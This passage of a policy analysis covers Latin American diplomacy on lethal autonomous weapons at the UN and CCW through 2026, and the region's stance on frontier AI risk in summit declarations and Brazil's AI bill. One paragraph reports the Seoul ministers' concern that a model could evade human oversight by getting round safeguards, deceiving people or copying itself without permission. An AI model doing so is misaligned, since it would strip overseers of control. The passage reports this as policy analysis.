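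A government that wanted little control could exploit "context-appropriate" by arguing that the context required little. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum, though not a precise one, and even Chile and Mexico accept that the degree of control may vary between the stages of a weapon's development and use. It is more useful to compare what states say an operator must be able to do. Mexico's list includes limiting the area and time of an operation, understanding the situation, and interrupting the weapon while it operates. It also requires the human decision to be substantive rather than nominal.

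### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP reported in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries had agreed to a text defining these weapons. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", is a fair question because governments accepted the same words with different ideas of their legal effect.

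In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition in paragraph 25 workable and principled, and urged governments not to narrow it. According to the United Nations transcript, the group rejected proposals to define the weapons by design purpose or primary function, and kept a definition based on what they can do. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by calling autonomous attack a secondary feature, or one that users are not supposed to switch on.

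The definition implies that a weapon can fall outside it if the attackers have themselves determined the "specific group of targets" the weapon is sent against. A commander could abuse this by trying to describe everything in a large area as one group, but the chair's distinction between a specific group and a general category of targets should make that harder.

The Latin American draft protocol's definition is slightly broader than the expert group's. The group's characterization has included identifying a target as well as selecting and engaging it, whereas the protocol does not mention identification. If people identified twenty vehicles as possible targets and a missile chose and struck one, the missile would have selected and engaged its target but arguably not identified it, so it might meet only the protocol's definition.

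The chair outlined the rest of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report affirms that humanitarian law applies and sets out related prohibitions and regulations. It requires human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and arrangements for responsibility. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

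By its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS had already moved far from the Latin American proposals. The draft protocol makes a lack of meaningful human control one of the grounds for a ban, while the GGE draft bases its bans on humanitarian law. The GGE draft treats human control as necessary for complying with that law, but lists the practical measures for achieving it as things states "should" do.

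The December text would prohibit states from using, making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law, but would let them keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft protocol has no such exception. The December text also does not provide for a register, annual reports or a compliance conference. It recommends preventing bias "as much as possible", whereas the draft protocol would oblige states to avoid data that could perpetuate bias.

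The GGE on LAWS draft also gives public conscience a smaller role than the draft protocol does. Under the draft protocol, offending public conscience can help make a weapon illegal, while the GGE draft mentions it only in a restatement of the Martens Clause.

At least one provision seems to have become stronger by September. The December draft recommended legal reviews of new weapons, but in the United Nations transcript Türkiye lists the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judges that the report does not reflect all the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

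### Five weapons under the different formulas

Governments have mostly avoided saying which particular weapons their proposals would ban, so the entries below are interpretations. The last column combines the September definition with the rules in the December draft.

| Weapon | Draft Protocol VI | Cuba | CARICOM | Expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Regulates | Unclear | No ban for targeting people | Regulates |
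| Munition that hunts radars | Regulates or bans, depending on control | Probably bans | No ban for targeting people | Regulates |
| Border gun that fires on people by itself | Bans if it cannot distinguish civilians | Bans | Bans | Bans unlawful use |
| Police drone that picks people to shoot | Unclear in peacetime | Bans | Bans | Does not cover peacetime policing |
| Software that recommends targets | Does not cover | Unclear | Does not cover | Does not cover |

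In automatic mode, a ship's missile defence detects an incoming missile, selects it and fires without waiting for a person to approve. Several governments told the Secretary-General that such systems should not count as autonomous weapons because they are defensive and their software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same response. The expert group's capability test weakens that argument, though the December draft left open the possibility of excluding some systems later.

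The missile defence can be covered without being illegal. It would meet most of the conditions that Chile and Mexico set for a lawful weapon, because it fires at objects, usually over a small area, and the crew can switch it off. Cuba's position is uncertain because its submission does not explain whether a weapon under human supervision can still be "fully autonomous".

A radar-hunting munition like the Harpy fails the 2022 draft's definition of meaningful human control if the operator cannot call it back. Yet a hostile radar is a lawful target, so the literal wording of Article 3 might still permit such a munition. The 2023 revision seems to ban it. The December draft is more lenient because it requires timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition that nobody can recall could meet that requirement by destroying itself when its fuel runs low.

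Commanders would still have to consider where the radars are. A search over open sea is easier to justify than one over a city, where an air-defence radar might be next to a hospital. If officers had already located a particular battery and sent the munition only against it, the weapon might fall outside the September definition.

The formulas differ most on the border gun. Suppose it fires at anyone its cameras detect crossing a line unless a supervisor intervenes. CARICOM would ban it because it targets people, as the Group of Ten would have done in 2021. The draft protocol would ban it if it could not recognise civilians or soldiers who had surrendered, and it very likely could not on a border that migrants and farmers cross. But the protocol's sponsors include "preventive" intervention in their definition of control, so they might accept a supervised gun on a battlefield if it could make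 those distinctions.

The December draft would forbid using the gun against civilians. It would also recommend restricting autonomous weapons to military objects, which would rule out deploying the gun, but a government that ignored this recommendation could still claim to be using the gun lawfully against enemy soldiers.

Whether a treaty would cover the police drone depends on the treaty's scope. A drone piloted by an officer who chooses when to fire is outside all the formulas except perhaps Cuba's. If the drone itself picks someone out of a crowd and fires a rubber bullet, it meets the technical definitions, which include weapons that only injure. But the expert group's text applies within the scope of the CCW, which covers armed conflicts, and an ordinary protest is not one. The draft protocol's ban on producing and possessing certain weapons "under any circumstances" might stop the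 police from buying such a drone, but the sponsors did not address this.

Software that recommends targets does not count as an autonomous system because an officer selects the target. But an officer who has ten seconds to approve each of a hundred recommendations, after which a weapon fires automatically, may contribute very little to the selection. Several governments in the United Nations report held that nominal human input is not enough, and Mexico's requirement of a substantive decision would be the best basis for treating the software and the weapon together as an autonomous system. Even then, software that only advises officers about ordinary artillery would not count.

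### Whether existing law is enough

The United States considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. In support, it told the Secretary-General that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, including the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, without legal controversy, and that more precise weapons can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia told the United Nations meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

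The region's own papers support this view. Argentina and 22 other states accept that autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are already prohibited in effect. The ICRC (2025) also describes the existing rules as technology neutral. A treaty that banned only those weapons would largely repeat existing law, though it might make violations easier to condemn.

Chile and Mexico reply that the law's basic rules date from a time when people made the necessary value judgements at the moment of using force. Proportionality, for example, requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The user of an autonomous weapon may have to do this hours before the strike, before anyone has found the target. The rule still applies, but it does not specify how long such a judgement remains valid or how large an area it can cover. A treaty could set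 those limits, regulate weapons during development, and prevent each country from adopting its own standard.

The same two governments believe that humanitarian law already implies a requirement of meaningful human control. Mexico concluded in 2024 that states therefore need to define how much control the law requires, although the belief itself might seem to concede the American point. Russia prefers to leave the matter to each state, but then two armies could use the same weapon with very different supervision and both claim to obey the law.

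The rules on legal reviews have a more concrete gap. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, but Türkiye is not a party, and it insisted in September that the expert group's text gave it no new duty. The draft Protocol VI would require every state that joined it to carry out legal reviews, including states outside Additional Protocol I.

The objection that existing law is enough is weakest against a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, and it contains no general rule against using an autonomous weapon to do so. Prohibiting machines from ever selecting people as targets would therefore require a new rule. The Latin American sponsors left that ban out of their 2022 draft and so gave up their clearest answer to the objection.

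## The treaty campaign at the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Since the Belén conference, governments that want a treaty have pressed for one in both the General Assembly's First Committee in New York, where a majority decides, and the CCW in Geneva, where any party can block a decision. They have used votes in the First Committee to put pressure on the CCW talks.

### Four votes in New York

On 1 November 2023 the First Committee adopted the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Austria led the 43 sponsors, six of them Latin American: Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico. According to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments'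 views, but did not call for negotiations.

The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the five opponents of the resolution. No Latin American government opposed it or abstained.

A vote in favour committed a government to very little. The United States voted yes, although its delegate said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and opposed any parallel process outside the CCW. Russia voted no, arguing that the resolution would take the subject away from the expert group, that autonomous weapons can make fewer mistakes than human operators, and that existing law needs no update (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). Both governments wanted to keep the subject in the CCW in Geneva, where either could block a decision.

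The committee also voted separately on eleven provisions of the text. Argentina supported them all. Cuba and Nicaragua abstained on a paragraph about regional events, and Nicaragua also abstained on one that mentioned human rights. Neither country's reasons are clear. Cuba's delegate spoke before the vote, but only about landmines and the arms trade. Iran, which also abstained on both paragraphs, objected that the first cited an event that had excluded some states and that human rights did not belong in the text.

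The second resolution passed on 5 November 2024, by 161 votes to 3 with 13 abstentions. It provided for two days of informal talks in New York in 2025, open to every state, including the Caribbean states outside the CCW. The talks would cover subjects such as ethics and human rights, which get less attention in Geneva. Brazil and Paraguay joined the six earlier Latin American sponsors. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, includes Paraguay as a sponsor, though the campaigners' list does not.

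Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few heavily armed states had narrowed the resolution. Those states had no veto in the First Committee, so the sponsors could have put a stronger text to the vote. The sponsors seem to have preferred a text that the military powers could tolerate and that did not compete with the expert group.

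The full Assembly voted on the same text in December 2024, with 166 in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to United Nations coverage of the meeting. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Argentina voted in favour, almost a year after Javier Milei became president.

Support fell slightly in 2025. On 6 November the First Committee adopted its third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. In 2023 the United States had voted yes and Israel had abstained. India, which had voted no in 2023, voted yes. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

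The 2025 resolution called on CCW parties to work towards completing the expert group's draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots regrets that the resolution did not renew the New York talks, which 96 states had attended in May. The resolution only encouraged governments to hold further exchanges, without specifying where or how.

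The official United Nations roll call shows fifteen Latin American votes in favour: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained. Bolivia and Venezuela do not appear in the roll call.

Venezuela was one of the resolution's sponsors, so its absence from the vote almost certainly does not reflect a change of mind. It had probably lost its vote over unpaid UN dues, since in the same session it also sponsored a Russian draft on outer space but was not among the countries recorded as voting for it. Bolivia did vote on other drafts that session. Its new president was to take office two days after the vote on autonomous weapons, and the delegation may have missed the vote.

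The fourth resolution went further by calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The First Committee adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. These figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), in a newsletter that Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. He names the same five opponents as in 2025, none of them Latin American. He does not name the nine states that abstained, so it is unclear from his account whether Argentina and Nicaragua changed their votes.

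| First Committee vote | For, against, abstaining | Main request | Latin American votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164–5–8 | A report on governments' views | None against, no abstentions |
| November 2024 | 161–3–13 | Two days of talks in New York | None against; Argentina in favour in the full Assembly |
| November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Completion of the draft elements in Geneva | 15 in favour; Argentina and Nicaragua abstained; Bolivia and Venezuela absent from the roll call |
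| October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Negotiations in the CCW | None against |

The vote totals barely changed over four years, but the requests became stronger. In 2023 the United States could support a report while still opposing a treaty. In 2026 a yes vote meant asking for negotiations to begin, although the resolution still referred to "an instrument", which need not be a treaty, and left the decision to the CCW.

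### The statement that Brazil delivered for 42 states

In Geneva, supporters tried to show that the expert group's rolling text was ready to be a starting point for negotiations. Brazil drafted a statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland and read it to the group in September 2025 on behalf of 39 CCW parties and three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) accepts that the text still needed work but calls it a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Governments could use the negotiations to settle any points they still disagreed on when the group's mandate ended.

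Twelve of the 42 states were Latin American: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. The other seven are CCW parties but did not sign: Argentina, Bolivia, Cuba, Honduras, Nicaragua, Paraguay and Venezuela.

A government could stay off the list without opposing a treaty. Two months later Cuba, Honduras and Venezuela sponsored the resolution in New York, and Paraguay voted for it. Cuba may have found the rolling text too weak, since its own proposal would ban every fully autonomous weapon. Small delegations also miss initiatives for reasons unrelated to policy.

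Argentina's absence from Brazil's statement is harder to dismiss, because it had co-sponsored the draft Protocol VI and was one of nine Latin American governments that submitted the two-tier proposal to the expert group (Argentina and others, 2022). The other eight all signed the statement.

The signatories agreed on less than the campaign might have hoped. They said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", which meant under its consensus rule, and their statement does not specify that the instrument must be legally binding. This helps explain how France, Germany and Italy could sign it alongside Costa Rica and Mexico. Brazil wanted more, and in a separate paper that November it repeated that its objective was a legally binding instrument (Brazil, 2025).

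Brazil and its partners also submitted the statement as a working paper to the CCW's annual meeting in November. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined by then, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) put the total at 46. The paper by Brazil and others (2025) lists only 44 states because Malawi and Samoa no longer appear. The twelve Latin American signatories are unchanged.

The annual meeting could not act on the paper. According to Brazil, procedural disputes prevented the parties from discussing any matter of substance for the third year running, and the chair of the expert group could not even present an oral report. The list of supporters still grew, and by September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

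### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, had to decide what would follow. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Under their plan, described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. The seven states proposed that negotiators build on the elements the expert group had agreed in September, and they did not list any prohibitions.

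The compromise was also written by a Latin American diplomat, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees. His draft mandate, circulated on 23 October, kept the goal of a protocol but allowed until 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year deadline and argued that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would waste everyone's resources. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

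The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia was expected to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations speak, a move aimed largely at the European Union.

 

Russia blocked the agenda, but delegates went ahead in informal, closed meetings. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

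A clear majority of states initially backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted one within a year. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But a majority cannot decide the outcome in the CCW, and the text weakened as the week went on.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening the main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. One proposed alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the verbs in the expert group's old mandate. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols.

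The majority gave up the protocol in stages during the night. It first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

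The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Stanciuc, a group of government experts will report back in 2028, and the decision places the work under humanitarian law but does not mention a legally binding instrument. The result could be a treaty or a set of voluntary rules.

A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one in 2024. Unlike the CCW's experts, that committee knew from the start that it was drafting a convention. Any state can stop the CCW's experts from deciding to draft one.

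The new mandate improves slightly on the old one, under which the group could only formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably, ABC News reported. It was a defeat for the campaign, because António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, and the 163 governments that voted in New York three weeks earlier had asked for the same.

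Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but the refusals he describes on the last night were Russian. Delegates told one another that Russia's negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel among the states that weakened the agreement. European diplomats cited by Stanciuc said Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules.

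Removing Russia's veto would therefore not have been enough to produce a strong treaty. Even two signatories of Brazil's 2025 statement did not call for a binding protocol. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument".

According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The fear was reasonable, because without a decision the expert group would have had no mandate, and two and a half years of work on the rolling text would have had no forum in Geneva. Brazil had also committed to negotiating within the CCW, where it could not get a mandate without Russia's agreement.

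But if supporters now ask the General Assembly to convene a treaty conference, the compromise lets opponents reply that talks in Geneva already cover the matter until 2028. Russia and the United States both used a version of that argument in 2023. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "diplomats are very slow."

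### Changes of government and the region's unity

In 2024 the region was still formally united. The UN Secretary-General's report lists all nineteen Latin American states, including Milei's Argentina, as joint submitters of the Ibero-American communiqué, which calls for a treaty. By the end of 2025 Argentina had abstained in New York and had not joined Brazil's statement in Geneva.

In 2023, under its previous government, Argentina supported every provision. In 2025, it supported only two of the eleven provisions on which the First Committee voted separately, abstaining on eight and opposing one. The two it supported are the opening paragraphs of the adopted resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). They recall earlier resolutions and affirm that international law applies to autonomous weapons. Argentina abstained on the third paragraph, which notes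 the serious challenges and concerns that the technology raises.

The timing of Argentina's abstention fits Milei's close alignment with the United States and Israel, since Argentina still voted yes in December 2024 and abstained only in the year the United States switched to no. But Argentina did not simply follow the United States. The United States opposed the whole resolution but supported seven of its eleven provisions, including the one on challenges and concerns. In the same session, Argentina voted for a text on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, on which the United States abstained. Argentina's retreat on autonomous weapons therefore seems to reflect its position on the subject as well as its alliances.

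A change of government cannot explain Nicaragua's abstention, because Daniel Ortega has been president since 2007. Nicaragua abstained on the two paragraphs that Argentina supported, one of which mentions human rights law, and voted for all three of the separately contested paragraphs that ask for action. It had also abstained on the human rights paragraph in 2023. Nicaragua seems to object more to the legal language surrounding the requests than to the requests themselves.

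Paraguay has wavered a little. It sponsored the 2024 resolution but not the 2025 one. It voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole but abstained on four provisions.

Elsewhere, new presidents have made little difference. Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay all changed president between the Belén conference and the 2025 vote. All five voted yes and signed Brazil's statement, and Mexico and Panama later proposed negotiations. Ecuador under Daniel Noboa and El Salvador under Nayib Bukele supported the campaign despite their good relations with Washington. Cuba and Venezuela, which do not usually side with those governments, sponsored the 2025 resolution.

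The number of Latin American governments sponsoring the resolution also grew, from six in 2023 to eight in 2024 and ten in 2025, while the total number of sponsors fell from 43 to 31 as many European states dropped out. By late 2025 every Latin American state except Argentina, Bolivia, Nicaragua and Paraguay had either sponsored that year's resolution or signed Brazil's statement.

More conservative presidents have since taken office in Bolivia, Chile and Honduras. None of the three voted against the 2026 resolution, though a government with doubts would be more likely to abstain than to vote against it.

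Argentina's departure matters more in Geneva than in New York. One abstention among more than 170 votes does not change the outcome in the First Committee, but Argentina could block a CCW decision on its own. It has not needed to do so, and Stanciuc does not list it among the governments that resisted binding rules at the review conference.

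## What reticence on frontier risk means and how far the record shows it

Argentina's abstention on autonomous weapons in 2025 was a recorded choice. There is no similar series of votes on frontier risk, so researchers have to infer a government's view from guest lists, joint declarations and draft laws. A government can seem indifferent without being opposed. It may have been absent when others discussed the subject, attended without speaking, or cared more about other problems with AI, such as fraud or discrimination. It may also seem indifferent when it is opposed, because it rejects the idea that frontier models could cause a catastrophe.

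An attendance list is enough to show that a government was absent, but absence reveals its view only if it was invited and declined. Showing that a government was silent on catastrophic risk takes more evidence. The best evidence would be a transcript in which the government discussed AI at some length but didn't mention catastrophic risk, even though it was on the forum's agenda. A joint declaration that omits the risk is weaker evidence, because a government that signed it may have argued for including the risk and lost.

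Low priority is relative, so testing for it means comparing how a government treats different dangers, including which bills it hurries or postpones and which harms it lists when it explains a law. Rejection requires an explicit act, such as an opposing vote, a formal reservation or a speech dismissing the danger. Opposing strict AI laws is not enough, because a minister may think a catastrophe possible and still doubt that a law passed in Santiago could prevent one when the companies that build frontier models are mostly in the United States and China.

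### What the governments signed at the summits

Two Latin American governments, Brazil and Chile, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The governments at Bletchley were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned control problems that arise when a model does not do what people intend. Brazil and Chile therefore accepted in November 2023 that both misuse and loss of control could be catastrophic. The declaration committed them to little beyond identifying the risks together and developing policies to address them.

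The absence of the other seventeen is weak evidence of their views. According to the British government's list of expert advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, the United Kingdom invited 30 nations to the summit, so most Latin American countries were not invited.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Ten countries, none of them from Latin America or Africa, signed the leaders' declaration along with the European Union. The next day, 27 countries, including Chile and Mexico, and the European Union signed a longer statement by ministers.

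The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the governments at Bletchley had been. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

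This is the strongest text on loss of control from any of the four summits. Its two Latin American signatories are the two governments that made the strictest safety demands on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2022. In Seoul they endorsed "meaningful human oversight" of advanced AI models, a phrase close to the "meaningful human control" that Mexico wants for weapons. Their signatures are evidence against the idea that governments worried about autonomous weapons ignore frontier risk.

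Brazil did not sign in Seoul, and neither did China or Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley text. Brazil may have sent no minister or disliked the wording, but its absence alone does not show which. It did sign the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris nine months later, along with Chile, Mexico and Uruguay.

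By then the subject of the summits had changed. The signatories of the Paris statement praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but their own priorities were access to AI, competition, jobs and energy use. The statement contains no warning of catastrophe and none of the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. It also covers only civil uses of AI, so a government could not have used it to link frontier models with weapons. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign it.

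The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the most Latin American endorsers and says the least about frontier risk. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists ten of the nineteen countries as endorsers: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit closed, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

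The New Delhi Declaration has sections on access to computing, economic growth, science, skills and energy. Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", but does not mention catastrophic harm or models that escape control. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

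The number of signatures is therefore a misleading measure of concern about frontier risk. Latin American signatories rose from two at Bletchley to ten in New Delhi, but over the same period the frontier dangers dropped out of the text. Colombia's signature in 2026 shows an interest in sharing the benefits of AI. Argentina and Uruguay did not reject frontier risk by not signing, because the declaration did not require signatories to acknowledge it.

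The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all endorsed the diluted New Delhi text. Nearly every other government there also said nothing about catastrophe, so a Latin American government's silence on it was not unusual.

### Expert panels and United Nations talks

The governments of Brazil, Chile and Mexico also each nominated a representative to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the main international assessment of the evidence. The panel's members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but Argentina, Colombia and Costa Rica are not among the countries named.

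In July 2025 Brazil's nominee was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor of mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo, and Chile's was the academic Raquel Pezoa. The British government expects panel members to promote the findings at home. But members give only technical feedback and do not endorse policy, so a nomination shows that a government wanted to take part but says little about its views.

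The United Nations has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose members serve as individuals. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Loreto Bravo of Chile and Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico among its members. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

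Paraguay's vote comes closest in this record to a formal rejection by a Latin American state, but the vote was about who should assess AI, and Paraguay endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month. A government can oppose a UN panel because it distrusts the UN or wants to please Washington, without having any view on how dangerous the models are.

Other governments in the region have taken leading roles at the UN. In 2025, Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that settled how the panel and a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, would work. El Salvador became co-chair of the dialogue with Estonia. It had signed none of the four summit texts, so judging it by the summits alone would give the false impression that it had no interest in the international governance of AI.

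The roles of Costa Rica and El Salvador are good evidence that Latin American governments take part in international talks on AI, but weaker evidence that they raise frontier risk in them. The dialogue covers all civil AI, including access, skills and human rights, and a co-chair is supposed to accommodate other governments' priorities, so a government can lead the negotiation without raising a particular danger.

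### What the governments themselves emphasise

Statements that Latin American governments have made outside the summits show the same pattern. In July 2025 Brazil hosted the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies in Rio de Janeiro, where they adopted a joint statement on AI governance. They wanted the United Nations to have the central role, and they stressed national sovereignty, development and fair access for poorer countries. They also accepted that governance should reduce risks. Brazil had endorsed the word "catastrophic" less than two years earlier, but at the meeting it chaired, the unequal distribution of AI was the larger concern.

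In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI by consensus, without a vote. No Latin American government objected, but that is weak evidence of enthusiasm. The resolution is mainly about using AI for sustainable development, though it is sometimes cited as proof of worldwide agreement on safeguards, as it was by the governments in Seoul.

Chile is the clearest example of how much a government's emphasis can depend on its audience. On 7 May 2024 President Gabriel Boric sent Congress an AI bill. The dangers it was meant to address, according to the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024), included subliminal manipulation, harm to children, mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, scraping faces from the internet, and systems said to read emotions at work or in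 school. Fifteen days later Chile signed the Seoul ministers' statement on biological weapons, deception and models that replicate themselves.

The Boric government is unlikely to have rejected frontier risk in early May and then accepted it later that month. It knew that other countries were dealing with the subject, since the message to Congress describes the safety commitments American AI companies made in 2023, including outside testing of their systems. But it did not treat those dangers as a matter for Chilean law. This is good evidence that frontier risk was a low priority at home, though either document alone would give a misleading picture of Chile's position.

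Mexico's most direct statement on severe harm is the one it signed in Seoul, though it has also brought a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons to the General Assembly. Costa Rica's demands in April 2026 for verifiable human control were about weapons. Colombia has not signed any summit text that mentions catastrophe.

Argentina is the country most likely to have rejected the summit texts, because President Javier Milei is hostile to regulation in general. It is missing from all four texts, but the first dates from November 2023, before Milei took office. The lists of countries do not show whether Argentina was invited to later summits or what, if anything, it objected to. Its paragraph-by-paragraph votes on autonomous weapons in 2025 are far better evidence of what it opposes.

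### Brazil's bill 2338/2023

National laws are a harder test of reticence, because a government has to decide what companies must do. Brazil's Senate approved bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. Most of the bill classifies AI systems by use, with stricter rules for some, such as hiring or credit scoring, but it also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

Under the Senate's text, the developer of a general-purpose system must make a preliminary assessment of the system's risks, including any "systemic" risk. If it finds a systemic risk, it must test the system before release, reduce the foreseeable dangers, and document those that remain. These requirements work much like frontier safety policies, and they show that Latin American legislators have not ignored the most capable models.

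The senators had different dangers in mind. Their definition of systemic risk refers to significant effects on individual and social rights. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would threaten the right to life and could fall within the definition, but the text does not specifically require developers to test for that ability or for attempts to evade oversight. Much would depend on how Brazilian regulators interpreted the text.

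The bill also prohibits AI in autonomous weapon systems, making it one of the few cases in which a Latin American legislature has dealt with both subjects together. But it exempts systems used solely for national defence, so the prohibition would mainly affect the police and private companies. It could leave the armed forces, whose weapons are the subject of the Geneva talks, largely unaffected.

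None of this is law yet. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, postponed the vote because the Chamber was still drafting its own text and wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July Congress had postponed it until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). The Chamber could keep, weaken or remove the duties on general-purpose models.

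The delay is evidence that Congress gave the whole bill low priority in an election year. It isn't evidence of a judgement on frontier risk in particular, since the bill's protections against discrimination and surveillance are delayed too. The Superior Electoral Court, meanwhile, set strict requirements for the 2026 campaign that companies had to comply with immediately. Brazilian institutions can act quickly on AI when the harm is near and the responsible body already has the power to prevent it.

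### Chile's bill

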